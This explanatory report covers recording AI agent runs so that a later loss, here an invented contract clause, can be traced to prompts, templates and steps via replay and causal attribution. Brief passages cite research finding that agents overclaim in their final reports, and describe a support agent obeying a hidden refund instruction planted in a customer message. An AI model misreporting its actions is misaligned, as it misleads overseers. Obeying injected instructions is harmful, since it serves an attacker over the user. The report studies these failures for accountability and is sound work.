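# Keeping records of AI outputs so that later outcomes can be traced to past instructions and decisions

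## What it takes to trace an outcome back to an AI output

Keeping records of AI outputs means storing data about each use of an AI system as it happens, so that somebody can later work out how a piece of advice, code or text came about. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed tracing an automated decision's inputs and effects across connected computer systems. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) called for organisations to keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its mistakes, so that others could review the whole process. The need has grown with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps and calls other software, often with nobody watching. Problems with an agent's work can go unnoticed for months.

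In an invented case, a purchasing manager at a pump manufacturer asks an AI agent on 14 January to draft a contract with a foundry for €2 million of castings. The agent searches the company's template library, looks the foundry up in an outside rating service and writes a draft. The manager edits it, a company lawyer approves it, and both sides sign. Clause 14 limits what the foundry owes for late delivery to 1 per cent of the price. In September the castings arrive late, the assembly line stops, and the company loses €400,000. It can claim back only €20,000, whereas the 10 per cent limit in its current template would have let it claim €200,000. The company needs to find out where the 1 per cent came from.

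To answer, the company has to connect the signed document to the run that produced it (one execution of the agent on one task), that run to the instruction or step that put 1 per cent into clause 14, and the September loss to the January record. Attribution here covers all three links. Some researchers use the same word for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, which is a different subject.

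### From the document to the run

A record, or log, is the stored data about one use of an AI system, including inputs, outputs, settings and times. For an agent, the中心 part of the record is the trajectory, the ordered sequence of model calls, tool calls, retrievals and results in one run. Engineers usually call a stored trajectory a trace and build it from spans. *A²E* (2026) describes a span as one operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Spans from the same run share an identifier, and each points to the operation that triggered it.

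That identifier is of little use if it appears only in the log. Suppose the manager ran the agent three times that morning and pasted a clause from the second draft into the third. The signed PDF has no run number, so in September an investigator has three similar trajectories and can only guess from times and wording which ones the text came from. Including the run number in the document would help. So would storing a fingerprint of each draft, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if even one character does.

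Once the manager has edited the draft, even a fingerprint can't link the signed text to the agent's output, because the signed text no longer matches any output exactly. If the company kept the agent's draft and the signed version but not the author of each change between them, it can see that "10" became "1" but not whether the change came from the manager, the lawyer or the foundry during negotiation. If it kept only the signed version, it can't see that the number changed, and the agent may be blamed for a person's typing error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one record per task, with an entry for each stage and each handoff between agents. A handoff from an agent to a person seems to need an entry too.

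### From the run to the instruction or step

Suppose the company has found the right run, and the agent's draft already contained the 1 per cent. There are still several possible explanations, and checking each one requires a different stored item.

The system prompt is the set of instructions the company attaches to every request. In January it may have included an instruction for the agent to accept a supplier's own terms if the supplier had an A rating. In May an employee rewrote the prompt and removed that instruction. If the company stores only the current text, a reader in September finds instructions that would not have allowed the clause and concludes that the model didn't follow them.

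The agent may also have fetched the wrong template, since the library holds one from 2022 with a limit of 1 per cent alongside the current one. A log entry showing that the agent had access to the library doesn't show which template it fetched. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore records the text that was in the model's context as it wrote, not what the agent could have looked up. Recording only the file name is also risky, because anyone can save a new template under an old name.

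If the rating service's answer is missing from the log, the service may have returned an A, returned an error that the model ignored, or never received the request. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a transcript usually can't distinguish such possibilities, because a request, a reply and an effect in the outside world all appear as adjacent text. She prefers a typed event stream, with separate entries for the software sending the request, the service answering, and the answer reaching permanent storage. A gap in the entries then shows which step is uncertain.

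The model may have changed. Providers can change the model behind a name, so the software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the name it requested and the name the provider reported back. A record also needs the settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Without the version and the settings, the company can't tell whether the fault lies with a model it no longer uses or with the one drafting its contracts today.

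Someone who has all these items can attempt a replay, which means running the recorded trajectory again, either unchanged or with one step altered. In an unchanged replay, the software feeds the stored model outputs and tool results back in, and so reproduces January's behaviour. In an altered replay, it swaps in, say, the current template and reruns everything that depended on the old one. Jarmak insists that the new branch must not overwrite the original, which remains the evidence of what happened. Models and the routing of requests change without notice, so giving the agent the same request again may not reproduce the original behaviour. *NovaFabric* (2026) calls such a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction." An altered replay partly shares this problem, because a model has to write new text after the changed step, and if the January model is gone, a different one will write it.

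The company knows that its lawyer approved the contract, but it also needs to know which text she saw. She may have read the draft before the manager's edits, or a summary that left out clause 14. The system in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) stores each human decision with the person's identity, the authority they claimed, the version of the policy in force and a fingerprint of what the screen showed them. The company also needs a record of the limits it intended for the agent, because a list of permissions alone won't show whether the agent exceeded them. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a purchasing agent, which may stay within its technical permissions and still go beyond what the organisation meant to delegate.

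*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires similar items for reconstructing a single trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, the link from the order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. Its worked example, also invented, follows a false headline that an agent stores as a belief and acts on days later. An investigator can trace the loss back to the headline, then search forward for every other order that relied on it. The pump company would want the forward search as well, because if the 2022 template caused the problem, other contracts signed this year may contain the same limit and not have gone wrong yet.

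All this gives an ordered account of the run that shows the possible causes of the clause. Whether that account is enough to prove that one of them was the cause is a harder, partly mathematical question.

### From the loss back to the record

An outcome join matches a result observed later to the record of the decision that preceded it. In the contract case, this is mostly a bookkeeping problem, though a difficult one. The accounts department books the September loss under a delivery number. The legal department files the contract under a contract number, and perhaps under a new one after an amendment in June. The agent's log uses a run number. Unless somebody recorded which numbers correspond, people may be unable to match the loss to the record of the decision, even if both survive. The record's retention period, the time before its keeper deletes it, must also be longer than the eight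 months the clause took to do harm.

The company lost €400,000, but clause 14 didn't delay the castings. It reduced the amount the company could recover, from €200,000 to €20,000, so the clause accounts for €180,000 of the loss, assuming the foundry would have signed at 10 per cent for the same price. A record that attaches "€400,000 lost" to the January run overstates the effect of the agent's mistake by more than a factor of two. The join therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened without the mistake, along with the date and the amount.

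### Who holds which part

No single party has the whole record. In the contract case, the company is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system for its own tasks, and the firm that supplies the system is the provider. The record might be divided as follows.

| Party | Part of the January record |
|---|---|
| User (the purchasing manager) | The wording of the request, uploaded files, account settings and permissions, edits made on a personal machine |
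| Deployer (the pump company) | Past versions of the system prompt, the template library, approvals, the signed contract, the September loss |
| Provider (the AI company) | The model version that answered, any instructions or filters of its own, the full reasoning trace |
| Tool operator (the rating service) | The request as it arrived, the answer returned, the state of its data that day |

Which records the deployer holds and which the provider holds depends on the set-up. If the company runs the agent software itself and only rents the model, it can log every tool call. If it buys a finished product, the vendor may hold that log.

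*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts what an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. It notes that developers and deployers often have material that the person reporting an incident lacks. The clearest example is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which a provider may hide from the customer or show only in summary. The provider, in turn, may have to ask the user which accounts and permissions they gave the agent.

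Records held by different firms can be matched only if they share an identifier. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. A rating service might not keep an equivalent ID, or might not keep it until September. Laws require some parties to keep some logs for a minimum time, but the four parties may keep theirs for different lengths of time. If the provider deletes its copy after a month, the pump company has to rely on whatever it saved itself.

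A log that the company can edit at will won't convince the foundry's lawyers. A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect later changes to its entries, but it doesn't ensure that anyone entered the right information.

### Why the agent's own account is not a record

Asking the agent afterwards does not replace this work. If somebody pasted clause 14 into a chat window in September and asked why the limit is 1 per cent, the model would have no information from January except what someone had stored and now gave it. It would probably give a sensible answer about market practice or the foundry's good rating, but it would be producing a reason that fits the contract, much as an outsider could.

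Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that whoever makes a decision should record the reasons when issuing it. Reasons written later may be accurate, but a reader can't tell them apart from a rationalisation. He draws on American administrative law, in which courts judge a government agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones.

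The summary that the agent wrote on 14 January, at the end of its run, is better evidence because the run was probably still in the model's context, but it is still text that the model composed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates the plan an agent states, the log of the tool calls it executed and the report it gives the user. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software writes the log, so the log can be used to check the other two. This check is worth making because Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, concluded that agents' final responses are not reliable accounts of their actions. Ren and colleagues call an agent's stated reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". They rank it below internal logs, and rank both below outside confirmation,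 such as a broker's statement.

The log should still include the agent's own statements, marked as statements. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* labels entries as facts or assertions. "Fetched the 2022 template" would be a fact and "standard terms, low risk" an assertion, though the label shows only where an entry came from, not whether it is true. Similarly, the reasoning trace may well lead an investigator to the template, but it can't by itself prove that the template caused the choice.

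### Investigation, accountability and training

People want these records for different purposes, and a log that serves one can be nearly useless for another.

An investigator wants to know what went wrong and how to stop it happening again. To find out, the investigator needs a record of the failed run that is detailed enough to replay it, including the full context, the versions used, and every tool result. The investigator also needs a way to search other runs for the same fault.

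Accountability means that somebody has to answer to somebody else for what happened. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) stress in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log can provide evidence for that procedure but cannot replace it. They also argue that different audiences need different evidence. An auditor needs permissions, policy versions and retained decisions, while an outsider affected by an action may need only a record of that action, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. Even a complete record of the agent's tool calls would not include the last two. To decide whether a record needs a particular item, Brandes suggests removing it and asking whether a reader can still explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. For example, if the lawyer checked only that clause 14 was lawful and nobody wrote that down,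 a reader in September may take "approved" to mean that she thought 1 per cent was a good deal.

Training uses the results to make the system draft better contracts. Long-horizon feedback is a training signal computed from results that appear long after the output, and credit assignment means deciding how much each earlier decision contributed to those results. The failed contract is of little use for training on its own. The trainer also needs the contracts that went well, including any that secured a lower price in exchange for a low limit on liability, with a comparable result recorded for each. Many methods also require the propensity, which is the probability with which the system chose the action it took, given what it saw. An investigator looking into clause 14 could manage without the propensity. A trainer who needs it can't work it out from the finished contract, and may have no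 way to compute it once the provider has retired the January model.

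## Formal results: what a record must hold to show a cause

Suppose the pump company's log is complete. It includes the draft of clause 14 and both possible causes of the 1 per cent limit: the 2022 template, and the January prompt together with the foundry's own terms. Two models could have produced this log. One copies whatever limit the template contains, and would have written 10 per cent with the current template. The other follows the prompt, and would have written 1 per cent with either template. The entries and their order would be the same for both models, so nobody can tell from the log whether the template caused the limit.

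*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels: which things occur together, what happens if somebody intervenes, and what would have happened in a past case had one thing been different. Observation alone isn't enough to answer questions about interventions, and experiments alone aren't enough to answer questions about what would have happened. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the answers at the second and third levels.

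The 2018 paper illustrates a retrospective question with a drug trial, in which nobody can go back and withhold the drug from patients who have already taken it. With an AI agent, somebody who has the right records can run it again from the same point and change one thing, so the practical issue is which records that requires.

### Measuring a step against the run that happened

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, defines the effect of a step as a contrast with the run that actually occurred. Give the outcome of a run a score Y, and write y for the score of the actual run. Now go back to step k, where the agent took action aₖ, and let the same model choose again in the same situation. Call the new choice a′ₖ. The effect of the step is the average score of the replays minus y. Its value depends on what happens to the later steps, and Mahale gives three versions:

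- Marginal total effect = E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), fresh noise after k] − y
- Total effect under common random numbers = E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), recorded noise after k] − y
- Direct effect = E[Y | do(aₖ := a′ₖ), recorded actions after k] − y

Here E[…] is an average over replays, and do(…) means that the investigator sets the action. "Noise" is the set of random numbers the software uses to pick among the model's possible outputs. In the marginal version, every later step chooses again with new random numbers. Under common random numbers, the later steps can still react to the change, but they use the same random numbers as in the original run. For the direct effect, the investigator forces every later step to repeat its original action, so any difference in the score must come from step k alone.

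### A chain of four steps

To compare these measures, Mahale builds a small artificial chain in which the right answer is known. He leaves the steps mostly abstract, but they fit the pump company easily enough. The agent picks a date format, fetches a template, picks a file name and writes clause 14. The first three choices are coin tosses. The date format and the file name have no influence on anything. The template is either outdated (1) or current (0), and the clause follows the template with probability q = 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. Suppose the template also goes into the contract as an annex, so that it matters in two ways. The badness of the contract is then

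Y = w × template + (1 − w) × clause, with w = 0.5.

In the actual run, the template was outdated and the clause followed it, so y = 1. The clause follows the template whenever its random number is below 0.9, and here the number was 0.77.

| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect, recorded noise | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date format (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Template (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
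| File name (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause 14 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the marginal column, the date format gets the same value as the template, which looks absurd. This happens because a replay from the date format onwards also picks the template at random again. Half of these replays fetch the current template, so the average score falls from 1 to 0.5. Replaying from the template onwards gives the same average for the same reason. Mahale proves that the two values are equal on every run of this chain, so no cut-off on effect size could separate them.

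With the recorded noise, a new date format changes nothing, because the template coin lands as it did before. With a new template, the clause reuses the number 0.77 and follows the template again, so half the replays score 1, half score 0, and the effect is −0.50. Holding the clause fixed lets only the annex change, which gives the direct effect of −0.25. The remaining −0.25 passes through the clause, and Mahale calls it the mediated effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) had already split an action's effect in a similar way, into parts that pass through later agents and parts that pass through the state of the environment.

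The direct effect also has a weakness, because it relies on replays that combine a current template with a 1 per cent clause, a combination the agent would write only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the forced continuation is, and treating the mediated effect as a rough bound when the continuation is implausible.

### When the decisive step scores zero

Even when the noise is recorded, a replay can miss a real influence. On about one run in ten, the random number behind the clause is above 0.9. An outdated template then comes with a bad annex and a good clause, and a current template with a good annex and a bad clause, so the score is 0.5 either way. Replaying the template choice with the recorded noise gives an effect of exactly zero, even though the template's direct effect is 0.25 in size. The marginal effect on these runs is also zero. More replays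 won't help, because the two influences cancel.

Mahale confirmed this in simulation. The clause had flipped in 18 of 300 runs, and the effect was zero in all 18. The effect is exactly zero only when the two influences have equal weight, and he found no exact zeros at five other weights. But an effect close to zero would still mislead. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, replaying an outdated template gives −0.1 on a flipped run and −0.5 on an ordinary run.

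An effect of zero can also mean that the model made the same choice in every replay, however much that choice mattered. This would affect any agent run at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always takes its most probable next word. The investigator then has to force a different action. Mahale suggests printing, beside every effect, the share of replays in which the action changed, so that readers can recognise such cases.

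We can also find the decisive step in this chain without the recorded noise, by comparing the expected score before and after each step. The expected score starts at 0.5 and stays there after the date format is chosen. It rises to 0.95 after the outdated template is chosen, stays at 0.95 after the file name, and reaches 1 after the clause. The template therefore raises the expected score by 0.45, while the inert steps leave it unchanged. On the flipped runs, the template raises the expected score by 0.45 and the clause lowers it by 0.45, so this method detects the case that both total effects miss. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, VinePPO, that estimates the same kind of difference.

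So it seems too strong to say that attribution is impossible without the noise. The jump of 0.45 measures how much the template changed the probability at the time. The company needs the noise to work out whether this contract would have come out differently in this particular run.

### Where the outcome became settled

Mahale takes his method of intervening from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026). In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and confirms it to the customer. An investigator who blames the step that issued the refund is blaming a mechanical consequence of an earlier decision.

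Shah's software goes back to each step in turn, resamples the model's choice, and runs forward several times with fresh noise. It then reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. Early steps get credit for everything that happens after them, so Shah picks the latest step whose interval still excludes zero rather than the step with the largest effect. He calls this the point of commitment, the last step at which a different choice could have prevented the bad outcome.

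Mahale ran this rule on 60 draws of his chain. The rule picked out the clause-writing step on all 60, but under recorded noise the template had the largest effect on 52. The other eight are probably the draws in which the clause flipped, since the template's effect is zero there. Mahale doesn't count the 52 disagreements as errors by Shah, because the point of commitment is where the outcome became inevitable, while the template is the step whose own action made the difference to the outcome. A company deciding where to put a human approval may care more about the point of commitment. If it wants to stop the same fault recurring, it should probably look at the template.

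Awkwardly, the cause that Shah's rule identifies on this chain can depend on how many replays are run. The clause-writing step counts as the point of commitment only because it has a little randomness left, worth −0.05. With few replays, the interval around −0.05 would include zero, and the point of commitment would move to an earlier step.

Neither rule works when two steps cause a failure only together. If the contract goes wrong only when the template is outdated and the lawyer's checklist is missing, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Mahale leaves such interactions out. Shah handles them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that could be held fixed. On an artificial model with two jointly responsible steps and one harmless one, the method gave 0.44, 0.45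 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909 against a true total of 0.91.

All of these checks used artificial models with a known answer, and Shah's demonstrations used mocked tools, which return prepared responses and have no effect on the outside world. They show that the arithmetic works when a replay is faithful. Whether a replay of a real agent is faithful depends on the model, the randomness and the environment.

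### Getting the same words from the same model

Setting a language model's temperature to zero usually doesn't make its output repeatable, though in theory it should. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

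The cause is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Occasionally a tiny difference changes which token is the most probable, and everything after it can change as well. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, and no customer's log includes that information.

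He then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do each calculation on the graphics processor, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The overhead of deterministic inference has since fallen a great deal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running open models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34 per cent. The overhead still varies a lot with the workload. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. It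 keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. They also found that changing only the server's load changed SGLang's answer, not just the odd phrase, on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Others have changed the scheduling instead. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kind, and gets repeatable results mainly by padding batches to fixed shapes. *BlockLock* (2026) prevents other requests in a batch from affecting a chosen one, and increases delay by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent in batches of four with short outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system whose developer built in repeatability from the start, using batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with minimal overhead.

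The argument that repeatable output takes too many resources is therefore no longer convincing, at least for someone who runs an open model on their own machines. The pump company rents its model, so it depends on the provider to switch on repeatable output and to keep the January model, software and hardware available. Without that, it can still replay the stored replies unchanged. *Chronicle* (2026) did this for six recorded failures and reproduced each one identically 20 times without calling a model. Engineers can use such a replay to test whether a new safeguard in the surrounding code would have stopped the failure, but not to find out what the model would have written with a different template. *NovaFabric* offers replays with altered model replies, but labels the feature experimental.

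### Keeping the same luck after a change

Changing one step changes the later prompts, so the recorded random numbers no longer correspond neatly to them. Shah identified this as the obstacle to using common random numbers and left it for later work.

Sampling can be pictured as a line from 0 to 1 on which all possible next tokens lie end to end, each taking up as much room as its probability. The random number picks the token at that point. If the altered prompt makes an early token slightly more probable, all the tokens after it shift along, and the same number may pick a different one. Mahale calculated how often the two picks match for artificial distributions that differ in 18 per cent of their probability. The best possible method picks the same token 82 per cent of the time. Reusing the random number on the line does so 41 per cent of the time with 32 possible tokens, and 0.4 per cent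 of the time in one setting with 100,000, which is closer to the size of a real model's vocabulary.

The best possible method requires the original probabilities as well as the new ones. Surio and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, which needs only the new ones. The software draws a separate random number for every possible token, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total, so a change to one token doesn't affect the random numbers for the others. By their formula, distributions that differ by 18 per cent still give the same token at least 69 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the vocabulary. They generate each random number from a key made up of the run, the turn, the line and the position in the line, so the next turn still gets the right numbers even if a replayed turn is longer than the original.

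Mahale never tested his calculation on a language model, but Surio and colleagues used theirs to train language models. They checked 1,036 decisions by search agents against estimates from 128 replays of each decision. Where a decision mattered, replays with fresh noise made a helpful step look harmful, or the reverse, 21.7 per cent of the time. With shared noise, the figure was 6.9 per cent. With a single random seed for each run, as ordinary serving software offers, it was 14.8 per cent, because one change in length misaligns the random numbers for everything after it. The models were small and searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with at most eight searches and graded answers. The method would be harder to apply to an agent with live tools.

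If nobody recorded the noise, an investigator can still work backwards from a finished text to random numbers that would have produced it, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows. These numbers are plausible but may not be the ones the model used, and the method assumes that the model picked its words by the Gumbel-max trick. That assumption matters because two ways of sampling can give identical probabilities and still imply different answers about what would have happened. Similarly, *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) shows that in systems of several agents, agent-specific effects generally can't be identified without an assumption about the noise.

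### Restoring the environment

The agent's surroundings must also be the same, and a snapshot that looks complete can leave out part of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then continued from them with a fixed script and no model. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would therefore have missed the fault. The snapshot had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed. After they saved that position, all 24 states matched the original run.

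Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to replay 71 recorded failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original run's printed outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Much of the gap was harmless, because in 25 cases the first mismatch was the expiry time printed in a login token, and at least 24 of those ended with the right database.

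The opposite error, where the checks miss a real difference, is more worrying. In one case, two replays passed every check, but the same follow-up program behaved differently in each. The program logged out with the current login token and then tried to use an earlier one. In one replay the two tokens were identical, so the logout cancelled the earlier one too. In the other they differed, and the earlier one still worked. The recorded run had printed only its first token, so comparing the printed outputs couldn't reveal the difference.

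Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that anyone who blames a step based on a replay should first replay the run unchanged and report how often it matches the original. They found no published method that does this. Shah's method provides for a match rate but gives no number. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to score diagnoses of agent failures, so replay errors could also affect its scores. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn about mistakes that have already had effects outside the run. If the agent had emailed the foundry about the 1 per cent limit, a replay that corrected the history but left the email in the foundry's inbox would represent a situation that could never have arisen.

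### Twelve requirements for a record

Mahale turns this into a specification with four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. L0 is the documentation and logging that the EU's AI Act calls for, in whatever detail the provider chooses. At L1, a reader can recover the steps of a run in order. At L2, an investigator can change one step and replay the rest with the original randomness. L3 adds what is needed to defend the attribution against an opponent's challenge.

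| Level | Requirement | What the record must hold or satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 | An identifier for the run, a number for each step, and the step whose output it used |
| L1 | R2 | The type of each step, such as model call, tool call or retrieval |
| L1 | R3 | All inputs and outputs, or fingerprints of them with the content stored elsewhere |
| L1 | R4 | The rule that scores the outcome, with its version; the rule may not call a model |
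| L2 | R5 | A key for every random draw, made only from the run, step and replay numbers |
| L2 | R6 | The model's probabilities at each draw, or a sufficient summary |
| L2 | R7 | The versions of model, software and hardware, and whether the output is batch-invariant |
| L2 | R8 | For each tool, whether it is safe to run again |
| L2 | R9 | The outside data that each tool read, and when |
| L3 | R10 | The same retention period as the system's technical documentation |
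| L3 | R11 | One party responsible for the whole run, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds what |
| L3 | R12 | Effects with their plus or minus signs, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined |

According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already reach L1, and the step from L1 to L2 is the large one. He ranks R5 as the most important requirement to adopt early, because it costs nothing at the design stage and nobody can add it afterwards. R6 is the most expensive, and he expects providers to negotiate a weaker version. Surio and colleagues' results suggest that providers could weaken R6 fairly safely if they sample with keyed Gumbel noise, since that method doesn't need the stored probabilities.

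R8 is needed because some tools must never run twice. A replay that reaches a payment should stop and record that it stopped. Without that record, the measured effect would silently leave out those runs.

R12 comes from a mistake in Mahale's plans. He had intended to rank steps by the share of their effect that passed through later steps. But a step's direct effect and its effect through later steps can have opposite signs. For example, a retrieval can support approving a loan and also cause a later check to raise a flag. In his worked case, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30, so the "share" is four thirds. Statisticians had described this problem in the 1990s.

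The pump company's obstacle at L2 is mostly that other parties hold information it needs. It can meet R1 to R4 on its own, but R5, R6 and much of R7 concern what happens inside the provider's servers, and R9 partly depends on the rating service. Mahale accepts that no provider can satisfy R11 alone.

R4 also limits what a replay can show about later outcomes. The score has to come from a fixed rule applied to each replayed run, and a replay ends where the run ended, with a draft contract. The company could score the limit in clause 14, but it can't replay the negotiation with the foundry or the late delivery in September. It therefore needs separate evidence that a 10 per cent limit in the draft would have recovered the company €180,000 more.

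No provider has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs by reasoning instead of measuring them. He also designed an experiment to test whether ordinary monitoring data can identify the steps that most affect a decision. It would rank the steps of real decisions by how long they took, how many tokens they produced and whether they came last, then compare those rankings with the steps' effects under recorded noise. The main test was whether the rankings place recent or wordy steps higher than their effects justify. Mahale published the plan without running the experiment because it needed a live system making regulated decisions, such as credit approvals, and he had no access to one.

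## Formal results: what a record must hold to be learned from later

An investigator who replays the January run is studying one contract, while a trainer works from hundreds, most of which went well, to find out whether a different way of drafting would have given better results overall. Replays can't answer that, because they produce a draft but don't show how the contract would have turned out. The trainer has results only for the choices the agent made.

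For simplicity, suppose the pump company's agent makes one choice at the start of each draft. It picks at random between the supplier's own terms (option A) and the company's template (option B), with probabilities that may depend on the supplier. A stored choice needs six items to become a training example.

| Item | In the January record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The request, the order size and the foundry's A rating | Nobody can tell which other cases resemble this one |
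| Action | Option A | There is no choice to credit or blame |
| Propensity | 0.8 | Comparisons with option B may be biased |
| Model version | Model, prompt and sampling settings | The trainer mixes choices made by different systems |
| Join key | Run number, contract number, delivery numbers | Nobody can match the September loss to the draft |
| Outcome | Empty until September, then an avoidable loss of €180,000 | There is nothing to learn from |

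The record has to keep the context as it was in January. If the rating service downgrades the foundry in October and somebody updates the record to match, the trainer will teach the agent to use information it couldn't have had.

### Waiting for the outcome

For most of the year, an empty outcome field may mean that the contract is fine or that the trouble hasn't arrived yet. Online advertisers have dealt with the same ambiguity for more than a decade. They want to predict the conversion rate, the share of people who buy something or take another agreed action after seeing an advertisement. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, noted that the purchase or other action can come up to a month later.

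*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) includes a small example of an advertiser's log. A click on 4 January led to a purchase on 12 January. For two other clicks, on 5 January and 30 March, the purchase date is "unobserved". If the advertiser trains a model on 1 April, the 5 January click has had 86 days to produce a purchase and the 30 March click only a day or two. A program that treats every missing purchase date as a failure gives both clicks the same label.

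One remedy is a waiting window, a fixed period after which an empty field counts as a no. The advertising company Criteo uses 30 days after a click by default, according to its *Attribution models for Custom reports*. In a public Criteo dataset, 13 per cent of purchases came more than two weeks after the click, so a two-week window would record those purchases as failures. A longer window gives more accurate labels but older data. The pump company might need a year, by which time the provider may have retired the model that made the choices.

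Tracing an outcome also requires a rule for choosing among several earlier decisions. Google's help pages for advertisers describe one that credits a purchase to the last event inside the window, with clicks taking precedence over views. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure cause, since some people would have bought anyway. An equivalent rule at the pump company might attribute the September loss to the June contract amendment, even if that amendment didn't change clause 14.

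Some systems don't wait for outcomes. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes one that records each click as a failure immediately and adds a duplicate marked as a success if a purchase follows. If 50 of 100 clicks lead to purchases, the log has 150 entries, 50 of them successes, so the success rate looks like 33 per cent. The trainer can correct this by dividing successes by failures, 50 by 100, because every click appears exactly once as a failure. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) addresses the wider problem of outcomes that are still missing at training time. Its method gives the training examples different weights, and it beat an existing method both on stored data and in live use.

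Chapelle's solution was to fit two models together. One gives the probability p that a purchase will ever happen. The other gives the delay, which he assumed to follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The likelihoods are then:

- Purchase observed after d days: p × λ exp(−λd)
- No purchase after t days: (1 − p) + p × exp(−λt)

In the second line, 1 − p covers people who will never buy, and the rest covers people who will buy but haven't yet. Dividing the second part by the whole gives the chance that a purchase is still to come. Suppose 10 per cent of clicks lead to a purchase, after 30 days on average. For a click with no purchase after two days, the chance is 9.4 per cent. After 86 days it is 0.6 per cent, so the trainer can safely treat the click as a failure. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the trainer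 then keeps the purchase model and discards the delay model.

An exponential distribution makes short delays the most likely, but Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays often don't follow this pattern. They can be periodic, and they vary from case to case. Their model learns the shape of the distribution from the data, and predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real dataset. The exponential model would suit contracts particularly badly. Clause 14, for example, can't cost the company anything until the castings are due, so the risk is zero for months and then jumps.

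The record should also allow for more than one outcome. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) covers clicks that lead to several purchases, with delays that differ between advertisers and change over time. A contract with monthly deliveries can likewise produce a loss in September and another in November.

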